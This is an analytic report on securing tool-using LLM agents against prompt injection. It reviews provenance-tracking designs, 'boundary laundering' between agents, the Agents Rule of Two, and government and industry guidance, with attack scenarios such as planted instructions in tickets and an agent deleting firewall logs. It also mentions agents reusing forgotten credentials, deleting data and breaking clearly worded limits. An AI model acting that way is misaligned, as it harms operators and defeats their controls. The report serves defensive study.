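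The trusted agent refers to untrusted data by an identifier. If it puts that identifier into a call that the untrusted agent could not make, the software pauses and shows the user the data, its source and its destination. The software also pauses before the trusted agent follows instructions found in untrusted data, such as a program's installation guide. The user can choose to allow the action once, always or never.

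On a modified AgentDojo with added data injections, attacks succeeded in 81 per cent of tasks against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, which completed only 12 per cent of tasks without falling to an attack. Prompt Flow Integrity completed 62 per cent, and no attack succeeded. But Kim and colleagues count an attack as stopped whenever the software shows a warning, reasoning that the user may refuse. No user made that decision in the test, so the zero success rate partly depends on assuming that users would refuse.

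The software raised 1.49 warnings per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every call. An employee who gave it 40 tasks a day would see about 60 warnings. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but only because they count any warning about untrusted data in a privileged operation as correct, even one about a harmless newsletter in a harmless email.

The decision can be hard, as the refund list shows. The software would warn the employee before the email went to finance. It cannot determine which text influenced the quarantined model's answer, so it lists every source the model read. If the model had read 40 tickets, the warning would list all 40, and the employee would still have to find the wrong account number.

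Prompt Flow Integrity took 63 per cent longer than an ordinary agent on AgentDojo and used 91 per cent more tokens. On a benchmark of operating-system tasks, it took more than three times as long. In 76 per cent of 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed but Prompt Flow Integrity did not, the failure occurred because the model misused the identifiers or asked the untrusted agent badly formed questions. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

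### Labels that disappear between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, but CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of agents can be vulnerable even if each runs CaMeL. In the paper's test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a third agent, which could send Slack messages and email. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

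The first two agents kept to their programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its message instructing the third agent, and CaMeL treats everything in that message as the user's request. The third agent's privileged model treated the planted instruction as trusted text and added an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, as long as one agent can use a tool's result in its instructions to another.

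Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. The instruction may not depend on any tool's output, and the interpreter enforces this. Everything from tools travels separately, with its labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model does not see it. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each model:

| Attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
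|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each agent, every attack that got past CaMeL used boundary laundering. Flash Lite's low rate of successful attacks without CaMeL probably reflects limited ability more than resistance to attacks, since it completed only 28 per cent of the ordinary tasks and may have failed at the attackers' tasks too.

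These designs reduce task completion less as models improve. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a plan in advance. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool replied. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for different ones, and the coordinator's program used it without detecting the mismatch. The privileged model also has to write code for results it has not seen, so somebody must document every tool's output format beforehand.

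### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, but that text can still influence which planned branch the program follows. For example, if the program pays invoices marked urgent, a stranger can mark an invoice urgent to trigger a payment. CaMeL's policies are meant to limit what passes through the permitted steps.

This guarantee depends on the privileged model receiving only trusted text, and the designs count tool descriptions as trusted. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the hostile instruction arrived in a tool description, so an operator who connects an outsider's MCP server exposes the privileged model to untrusted text from the start.

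These designs also need correct labels. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test with 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a block of outside text. A defence that relied on provenance alone let all 40 through because the whole document was labelled as trusted. Companies often produce such documents, for example when an employee pastes a customer's email into a report.

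*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter can also make mistakes, because its tracking misses some dependencies. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an untrusted email mentions a refund. If the email doesn't mention one, the change never runs and the value keeps its trusted label, even though it reveals that the email didn't mention a refund. Each such case leaks one bit. Peters-Gill and colleagues concede that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. FIDES deliberately does not block such indirect leaks, because doing so would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read anything private.

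None of these designs ensures that the quarantined model's answers are true. A hostile email can tell it to write an empty summary, and Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only alter text as successes. The refund list is exposed to this kind of attack. If the operator lets the body of a message depend on untrusted text, the false account number goes through. Forbidding this also blocks every honest refund, because all the bank details come from tickets. To avoid both problems, the operator would have to take the account numbers from verified customer records, which changes the task.

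Someone also has to write the policies, which CaMeL's developers list as a limitation, along with the burden on users who must approve exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. If a policy trusted every address in the company, hostile text could make the agent send a salary list to any colleague, even if the interpreter enforced the policy correctly.

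### The Agents Rule of Two

Few developers will build a custom interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that they can apply to a design on paper. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

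An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta adapted the rule from Willison's lethal trifecta and from a rule for Google's Chromium browser, under which code should not combine untrusted data, unsafe implementation and high privilege.

The support agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' tickets, opens account records and sends email. Its operator could remove A by accepting tickets only from verified senders, remove B by withholding the account tool, or restrict C by having a person check each reply. An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems.

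Six months later, attackers exploited Meta's own Instagram recovery tool, which appears to have had all three properties without the validation the rule requires.

One objection is that two properties can be enough for harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and can post to a company's public page could publish a scam without access to anything private. Yet the rule's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels every pair "Safe". In its text, Meta is more careful. It promises only to avoid the most serious consequences, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

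Evoke Security (2025), which sells security services, objects that human approval moves the burden to users. Meta acknowledges that the rule suits background agents poorly because nobody is there to approve their actions. It hopes that other models will eventually supervise these agents, which would make the safeguard depend on a model's judgement again.

The rule is also coarse, because it treats an agent that can send one fixed message to one address much like an agent that can email anyone, unless the developer decides that the narrower permission doesn't count as C. Provenance tracking can allow the fixed message and block an email to another address in the same session. But a developer can apply the rule in an afternoon and see which agents need closer attention.

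### Guarantees by design or better training

The argument for design starts from the fact that security engineers normally build on protections that always work. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory so that it never runs the contents as code. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could build on a mark that worked only most of the time, and they consider provable defences on top of a probabilistic model "perhaps impossible". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) likewise argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommends agents that can do only certain kinds of task.

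*ReasAlign* (2026), which proposes a training method, objects that such guarantees require elaborate policies and system designs. Training can also preserve more of an agent's usefulness. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that one reinforcement-learning method cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 26.7 to 0.7 per cent, while task completion fell from 92.8 to 82.5 per cent. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, so the result may not hold against attackers who adapt.

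Training has a clearer advantage where tools are too general for a policy to describe. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified check based on CaMeL's principle, and another based on Progent, on agents that run shell commands. Neither measurably reduced attacks, but a defence built into the model did. The result applies only to these adaptations, not to CaMeL itself. Christodorescu and colleagues say that CaMeL and FIDES need each tool to have a clear meaning, and the result fits that condition because a general-purpose shell has no meaning that a policy could use.

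The strongest models have changed the trade-off between security and completed tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, undefended GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, so CaMeL could only reduce the number of tasks it completed. They warn against reading this as immunity to adaptive attackers. The remaining risk may not justify a drop of about 14 percentage points in task completion for an agent that summarises newsletters. A guarantee that holds against attacks not yet invented is worth much more for an agent that makes payments, and its calls are specific enough for a policy to cover.

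An operator can also use a better-trained model inside a provenance-tracking design. It writes better programs as the privileged model, which is why CaMeL's drawbacks have shrunk. As the quarantined model, it should be harder to trick into returning a false address or account number, an error that labels cannot correct.

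## What government guidance recommends, and what supports it

Governments also advise operators on how far to trust a model and how tightly to restrict its tools. In April 2024 their guidance mostly covered outsiders who might attack or steal an AI system, but by May 2026 the main concern was what the system could do with its own permissions. The 2026 guidance contains no tests of its recommendations, so support for them has to come from other people's experiments and from incidents.

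### The 2024 baseline

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with six other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use their own machines or a private cloud to run AI systems built by somebody else. The agencies worry most about theft, especially of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They recommend isolated storage for the weights and two-person control over access to them.

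The agencies' advice on APIs covers only those that the AI system exposes to other programs. They recommend requiring callers to authenticate and checking incoming data for malicious input such as prompt injections. These measures mainly address direct misuse of those APIs. The agencies give no advice on which APIs the model itself may call, with whose credentials or with what arguments. They mention least privilege once, in the conclusion, as a concept for controlling access to the AI system.

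A company could follow nearly all of this guidance and still give its support agent a tool that opens any customer's account. Two of the agencies' general recommendations would help a little: running models in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems) and setting firewalls to permit only listed connections. Such a firewall could stop the agent from contacting an attacker's website, but not from sending an email through the company's own mail service. Agents were less common when the guidance was published, although Rehberger had demonstrated tool abuse through ChatGPT plugins almost a year earlier.

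### Why the UK rejects the comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues for putting the limits outside the model and warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection leads developers to expect a complete fix. A language model only predicts the next token, so developers who train it to rank instructions, or who mark which text is data, are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

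David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. The argument is based on how current models work and includes no measurements. David C's confidence in the conclusion also varies, from calling it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection to arguing that the risk can't be removed.

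The practical advice is the same whichever version is right. David C recommends planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the support agent, the worst case would be sending every customer's record to any address. Assuming the worst case greatly overstates the expected harm from a robust model, but it is a sensible basis for choosing permissions because no test can show that a model will resist every future attack.

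David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the support agent handled a ticket from customer 88, it could look up customer 88 and nobody else. The rule is harder to apply when a task combines text from many people. An agent that summarised forty customers' tickets together would keep only the permissions that all forty customers share, which might not include any that the task needs. FIDES has a similar difficulty with its sets of permitted readers.

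David C suggests logging failed tool calls to detect attacks, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine one. This should work against someone who keeps sending tickets to one company, but less well against malicious text on a public web page, which might fail only once at each of a thousand companies.

### The six-agency guidance of May 2026

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced new joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). Six agencies from the same five countries, all of which had worked on the 2024 document, wrote the guidance. This time they call strict adherence to least privilege "critical".

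The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The support agent opens customer records, so it would probably not meet this standard. The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process before automating it with an agent.

An agent should count as "low-risk" only if its permissions and surroundings are low-risk as well as its task. Cline's agent only sorted issues on a public website, but it could run commands on a machine that shared files with the company's release system. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. Doing so would have revealed the danger if the classification had included the agent's shell commands.

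Most of the document consists of controls for designing, building and running agents. An agent should have access only to the resources and operations it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. If one part of a task requires more access, the extra permission should end with that part. For example, the support agent might get access to billing records for a disputed invoice and lose that access after answering the ticket.

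The agencies recommend that agents use only tools and versions on an approved list, which the operator rechecks regularly. The list names versions because software can change after approval, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where an outside server altered its tool description. But an operator can fix the version only of software it controls. If another company runs the MCP server, that company may change the program without telling anyone. The agencies also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

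Software should check authorisation at every request, through a central component that applies the operator's policy. The agencies give an example of what can happen when software relies on earlier checks instead. Their agent, much like the one in the running example, sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. It uses permission decisions stored when it started, so it can still call sensitive account functions after an attacker takes over a scheduling component. The attacker then moves on to other agents that handle billing and refunds. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same warning about reusing old checks.

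Each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job ends. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing a credential only when the agent needs it. They also recommend separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the support agent, the component that reads tickets could run without an email tool, and the one that sends replies could run without access to the raw tickets.

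The agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges. Any permission that one agent delegates to another should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. The designer or operator, not the agent, should decide in advance when a person's approval is needed, because injected text could lead the agent to treat a payment as routine. This applies especially to actions where a mistake would do serious harm. The agencies' examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the network). Taken literally, the last example would require approval for every reply the support agent sends to a customer.

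Besides restricted permissions, the agencies recommend filters that look for injected instructions, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and detailed logs. They do not rank these measures, so an operator with a small budget would have trouble deciding which to adopt first.

### The procurement agent and the patching agent

Two of the agencies' scenarios show how much the choice of control matters. In one, an organisation lets an agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.

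Minimum permissions would have prevented the contract changes, since an agent that approves purchases needs to read contracts but not edit them. They would not have prevented the payments, because approving purchases is the agent's job. The most relevant recommendation for the payments is human approval of high-impact actions, which works only if the reviewer notices something wrong. A stronger check would have the payment system compare each request with an existing order and the supplier's recorded bank details. The agencies recommend checking every request but do not specify this comparison.

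The scenario does not specify how the attacker used the agent's privileges. If the compromised tool ran with the agent's credential, giving each tool a separate, narrow credential would have stopped the attack there. If the tool instead returned text that misled the agent, the agent would have made the harmful calls itself, using valid tool credentials.

In the other scenario, an agent installs software patches on company devices and can write to almost any part of their file systems. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need.

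The agencies' most reliable recommendation is to isolate agents so that they have no write access to logs. The deletion would then fail regardless of what the insider typed or how the model interpreted it. Copying the logs to another machine that the agent can't change would be safer still, because patch installers often need administrator rights, which can override restrictions on individual files. The agencies also recommend having a person review any request to delete logs before it runs, and checking which group the caller belongs to. The group check would have stopped this insider, but not an authorised administrator with the same intention.

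| Recommended control | Procurement agent | Patching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | Stops contract changes, but not payments | Stops the deletion if logs are out of reach |
| Approved tools and versions | Helps only if the compromise required an unapproved version | No effect |
| Authorisation at each request | Stops payments only if the check covers their details | Stops the deletion if the check covers who asked |
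| Short-lived credentials | Little effect while the agent is running | No effect |
| Human approval | Stops payments if the reviewer spots the problem | Stops the deletion if the reviewer spots the problem |

### Evidence for each recommendation

The agencies wrote their scenarios to illustrate risks, so the scenarios can't show how often such attacks happen or how many of them a control would prevent. Separate research supports some of the recommendations much better than others.

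| Recommendation | Best available evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | Tests of Progent's rules for tool calls; the GitHub, Cline and PocketOS cases | Good, though the tests used simulated services |
| Authorisation at each request | Tests of Progent and of MAP, which checks database commands | Good, if the check covers arguments as well as the agent's identity |
| Separate roles for reading and acting | Tests of CaMeL and FIDES | Good for strict separation, weak for role names alone |
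| No self-granted privileges | Progent's solver, which prevents a policy from widening automatically | A logical guarantee, with few tests of attacks against it |
| Short-lived credentials | The Cline and PocketOS cases | Incidents only |
| Approved tools and versions | The WhatsApp demonstration | One demonstration, and no measured effect |
| Approval points chosen by designers | Tests with simulated reviewers | No measurements with real users |
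| Agreement among several agents | None | Attacks that work on several models count against it |
| Low-risk tasks only | Red-team tests in which every model failed at least once | Indirect |
| Gradual deployment | None | Untested |

The recommendation to give agents only the minimum permissions has the broadest support. Surveys show that excess permissions are common, incidents show the harm they can cause, and Progent stopped most test attacks with little effect on ordinary tasks. The tests are stronger evidence for detailed rules than for simply removing tools, so a company that gave its agent a short tool list but left the tools' arguments unrestricted would get less protection than these results suggest.

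The evidence for separate roles comes from designs much stricter than what the agencies recommend. CaMeL and FIDES control what passes between the part that reads and the part that acts. Tests of multi-CaMeL showed that if a "Reader" can write free text into an "Actuator's" instructions, a hostile sentence can reach the Actuator too. The agencies ask for clear boundaries and controls on handovers but do not specify that untrusted text must stay out of the instructions.

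Some recommendations need little testing because their effect follows from how the software works. For example, an expired credential no longer gives a thief access. Automatic expiry within a day would have disabled the publishing token that Cline left active by mistake. But expiry mostly protects against direct misuse of a credential.

Recommendations that depend on someone's judgement, such as human approval, need testing far more. For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. But a single text may mislead all of them, since some attacks in the 2026 contest worked on every model tested. The agencies also recommend trust scores for agents and cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. No one has measured how well trust scores prevent tool abuse, and the proof would still succeed during an injection because the injection doesn't change the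 agent's code.

The US government has measured how easily injections can hijack models. Besides its work on the 2026 contest, CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones. In some cases, attackers got DeepSeek's models to send phishing emails, run malware or leak login details. These tests compare models under attack, so they support limiting what agents can do but can't show which limits work best.

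### Newer official work

Much of the official work since then concerns agent identity, or how a service can determine which agent is calling, for whom, and with what permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised the subject on 5 February 2026 in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

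In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on those comments to describe bad habits that are returning with the use of agents. People give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell later who did what. Developers leave long-lived API keys in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. The post also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access, much as the PocketOS agent did in April.

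The post names several standards that could make permissions narrower. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can describe a particular action, such as one payment of a stated amount. Transaction Tokens, a standard still in development, would carry the details of a permission from one agent to the next, so that the permission could narrow as agents delegate work. These standards could carry the limits a service needs to check, but someone still has to set them.

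NIST is more cautious than the six agencies about human approval. It compares frequent requests from agents with a known attack on login systems, in which criminals keep sending a user notifications until the user accepts one. An agent that keeps asking can train its user to click "allow" without thinking. Both documents support approval for important actions, but neither specifies how many requests it takes for people to stop paying attention.

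*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October with principles for systems that manage agents' identities. In September, NIST had finished more general guidelines on access tokens, which it presents as a way for organisations to avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026). The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for API access. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as advice for government agencies and cloud providers. An operator could use them to carry out the recommendation on short-lived credentials, with the same limited benefit against tool abuse.

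The most recent joint guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies think some may suit companies that deploy such agents. The agencies again recommend least privilege, along with limiting network access to a strict list of destinations and routing it through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and mistakes in their environment.

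One practice the agencies recommend, giving instructions that clearly state a task's scope and limits, has direct experimental support. Coding agents obeyed such instructions in reruns by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. However, GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke a clearly worded limit that blocked its goal, which is a good reason to combine these instructions with the network restrictions.

The October document defines a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, but the misuse of Cline's agent would not, even though both agents had more access than they needed. Injections may still qualify as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, but a company that bases its reporting only on the new definition could miss them, and there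 is already little public record of injections.

### Where industry agrees and where it allows more

Industry guidance also puts the important limits outside the model, as the agencies do. A month after the six agencies published their guidance, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published an overview, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It recommends least privilege, sandboxes and tool limits that text in the agent's context can't override. Citing a May 2026 NSA paper on MCP, the forum also warns that the protocol's access controls depend on how carefully developers implement them.

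AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, is more specific about how to enforce such limits. It recommends that software outside the model check every tool call against a policy that refuses anything not expressly permitted. The policy should also cover the call's arguments, because developers often validate what users type but trust what the model writes. Each tool, and each MCP server that offers tools, should have an approved version and a date on which its review expires. AWS ranks companies on five levels, from those that let the agent's reasoning decide what it may do to those that test and update their controls automatically. The descriptions of the higher levels name Amazon products, so the guidance also promotes them, but the checks do not depend on Amazon.

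AWS proposes passing the identity of the person who started the task along with each call. This would have helped with the patching agent, because the service could have identified the request as coming from someone outside the IT group. It would not expose a hostile support ticket, because a legitimate employee started that task.

The clearest disagreement is about which tasks are acceptable for agents. AWS expects some agents to go beyond low-risk work, for example by deleting data or making financial transactions, and asks for a person's approval when the risk is high. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that skilled, risk-tolerant users may give agents sensitive or high-stakes work, and advises companies to weigh security against usability.

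The forum is also more flexible about tools. It describes directories of vetted tools to which users can add their own, with a sandbox for testing the additions before they reach real data. Under the six agencies' advice, an agent could use such a tool only after someone had put it on the approved list. Neither side is well placed to judge the trade-off between security and usefulness, because the forum's members sell agents and would lose business if customers kept to low-risk tasks, while a security agency attracts criticism for a breach but seldom for the useful work its advice prevented.

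### The cost in usefulness and the case for gradual deployment

Strict limits can remove much of an agent's advantage, which is that nobody has to plan its steps beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum raises this objection even to permissions that expire after each task. For example, an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day would need new permission each day, even though a main attraction of agents is that they handle recurring work. The forum treats how to grant permissions only when needed as an open research problem.

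Tests show that some types of limit reduce an agent's usefulness more than others. Progent left an agent's completion of ordinary tasks almost unchanged, whereas FIDES cut it by nearly half in the banking tests. The advice to use agents only for low-risk work reduces their usefulness most, because it rules out whole categories of task, including some for which narrow permissions might have been enough.

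The six agencies recommend gradual deployment. An organisation should start with a clearly defined, low-risk task and few permissions, then extend the agent's access and independence as it learns how the agent behaves. If evaluations reveal failures, it should withdraw permissions. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The restriction to low-risk tasks therefore seems temporary, although the agencies give no test for when it should end.

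A company might start by having the support agent draft replies for an employee to send. It could later let the agent answer simple questions automatically, and only then let it look up the ticket author's own account. At each stage, the company would learn about ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers or failed searches, before they could do much damage.

A company would learn much less about attacks from a trial without incidents. In the October 2025 web crawl, about eight pages per million contained planted instructions. At that rate, an agent that read 10,000 pages during a trial would have less than a one-in-ten chance of encountering one. If the company then extended the agent's permissions because nothing had gone wrong, it would be relying mainly on the absence of attackers. Tickets may contain more hostile text than web pages.

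The company therefore needs red-team tests before each extension of access, with attackers who adapt to its particular tools. The agencies recommend red-teaming, but they concede that the results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" with such methods, and add that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. Gradual deployment depends on evaluations to decide when an agent is ready for more access, so these limits weaken the agencies' answer to the objection.

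Reversibility helps even when an evaluation misses something. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and Railway's 48-hour delay would let a customer cancel an agent's deletion. But the company can't recall a customer's record that an agent has emailed to a stranger, so permission to send data out should be among the last that an agent receives.
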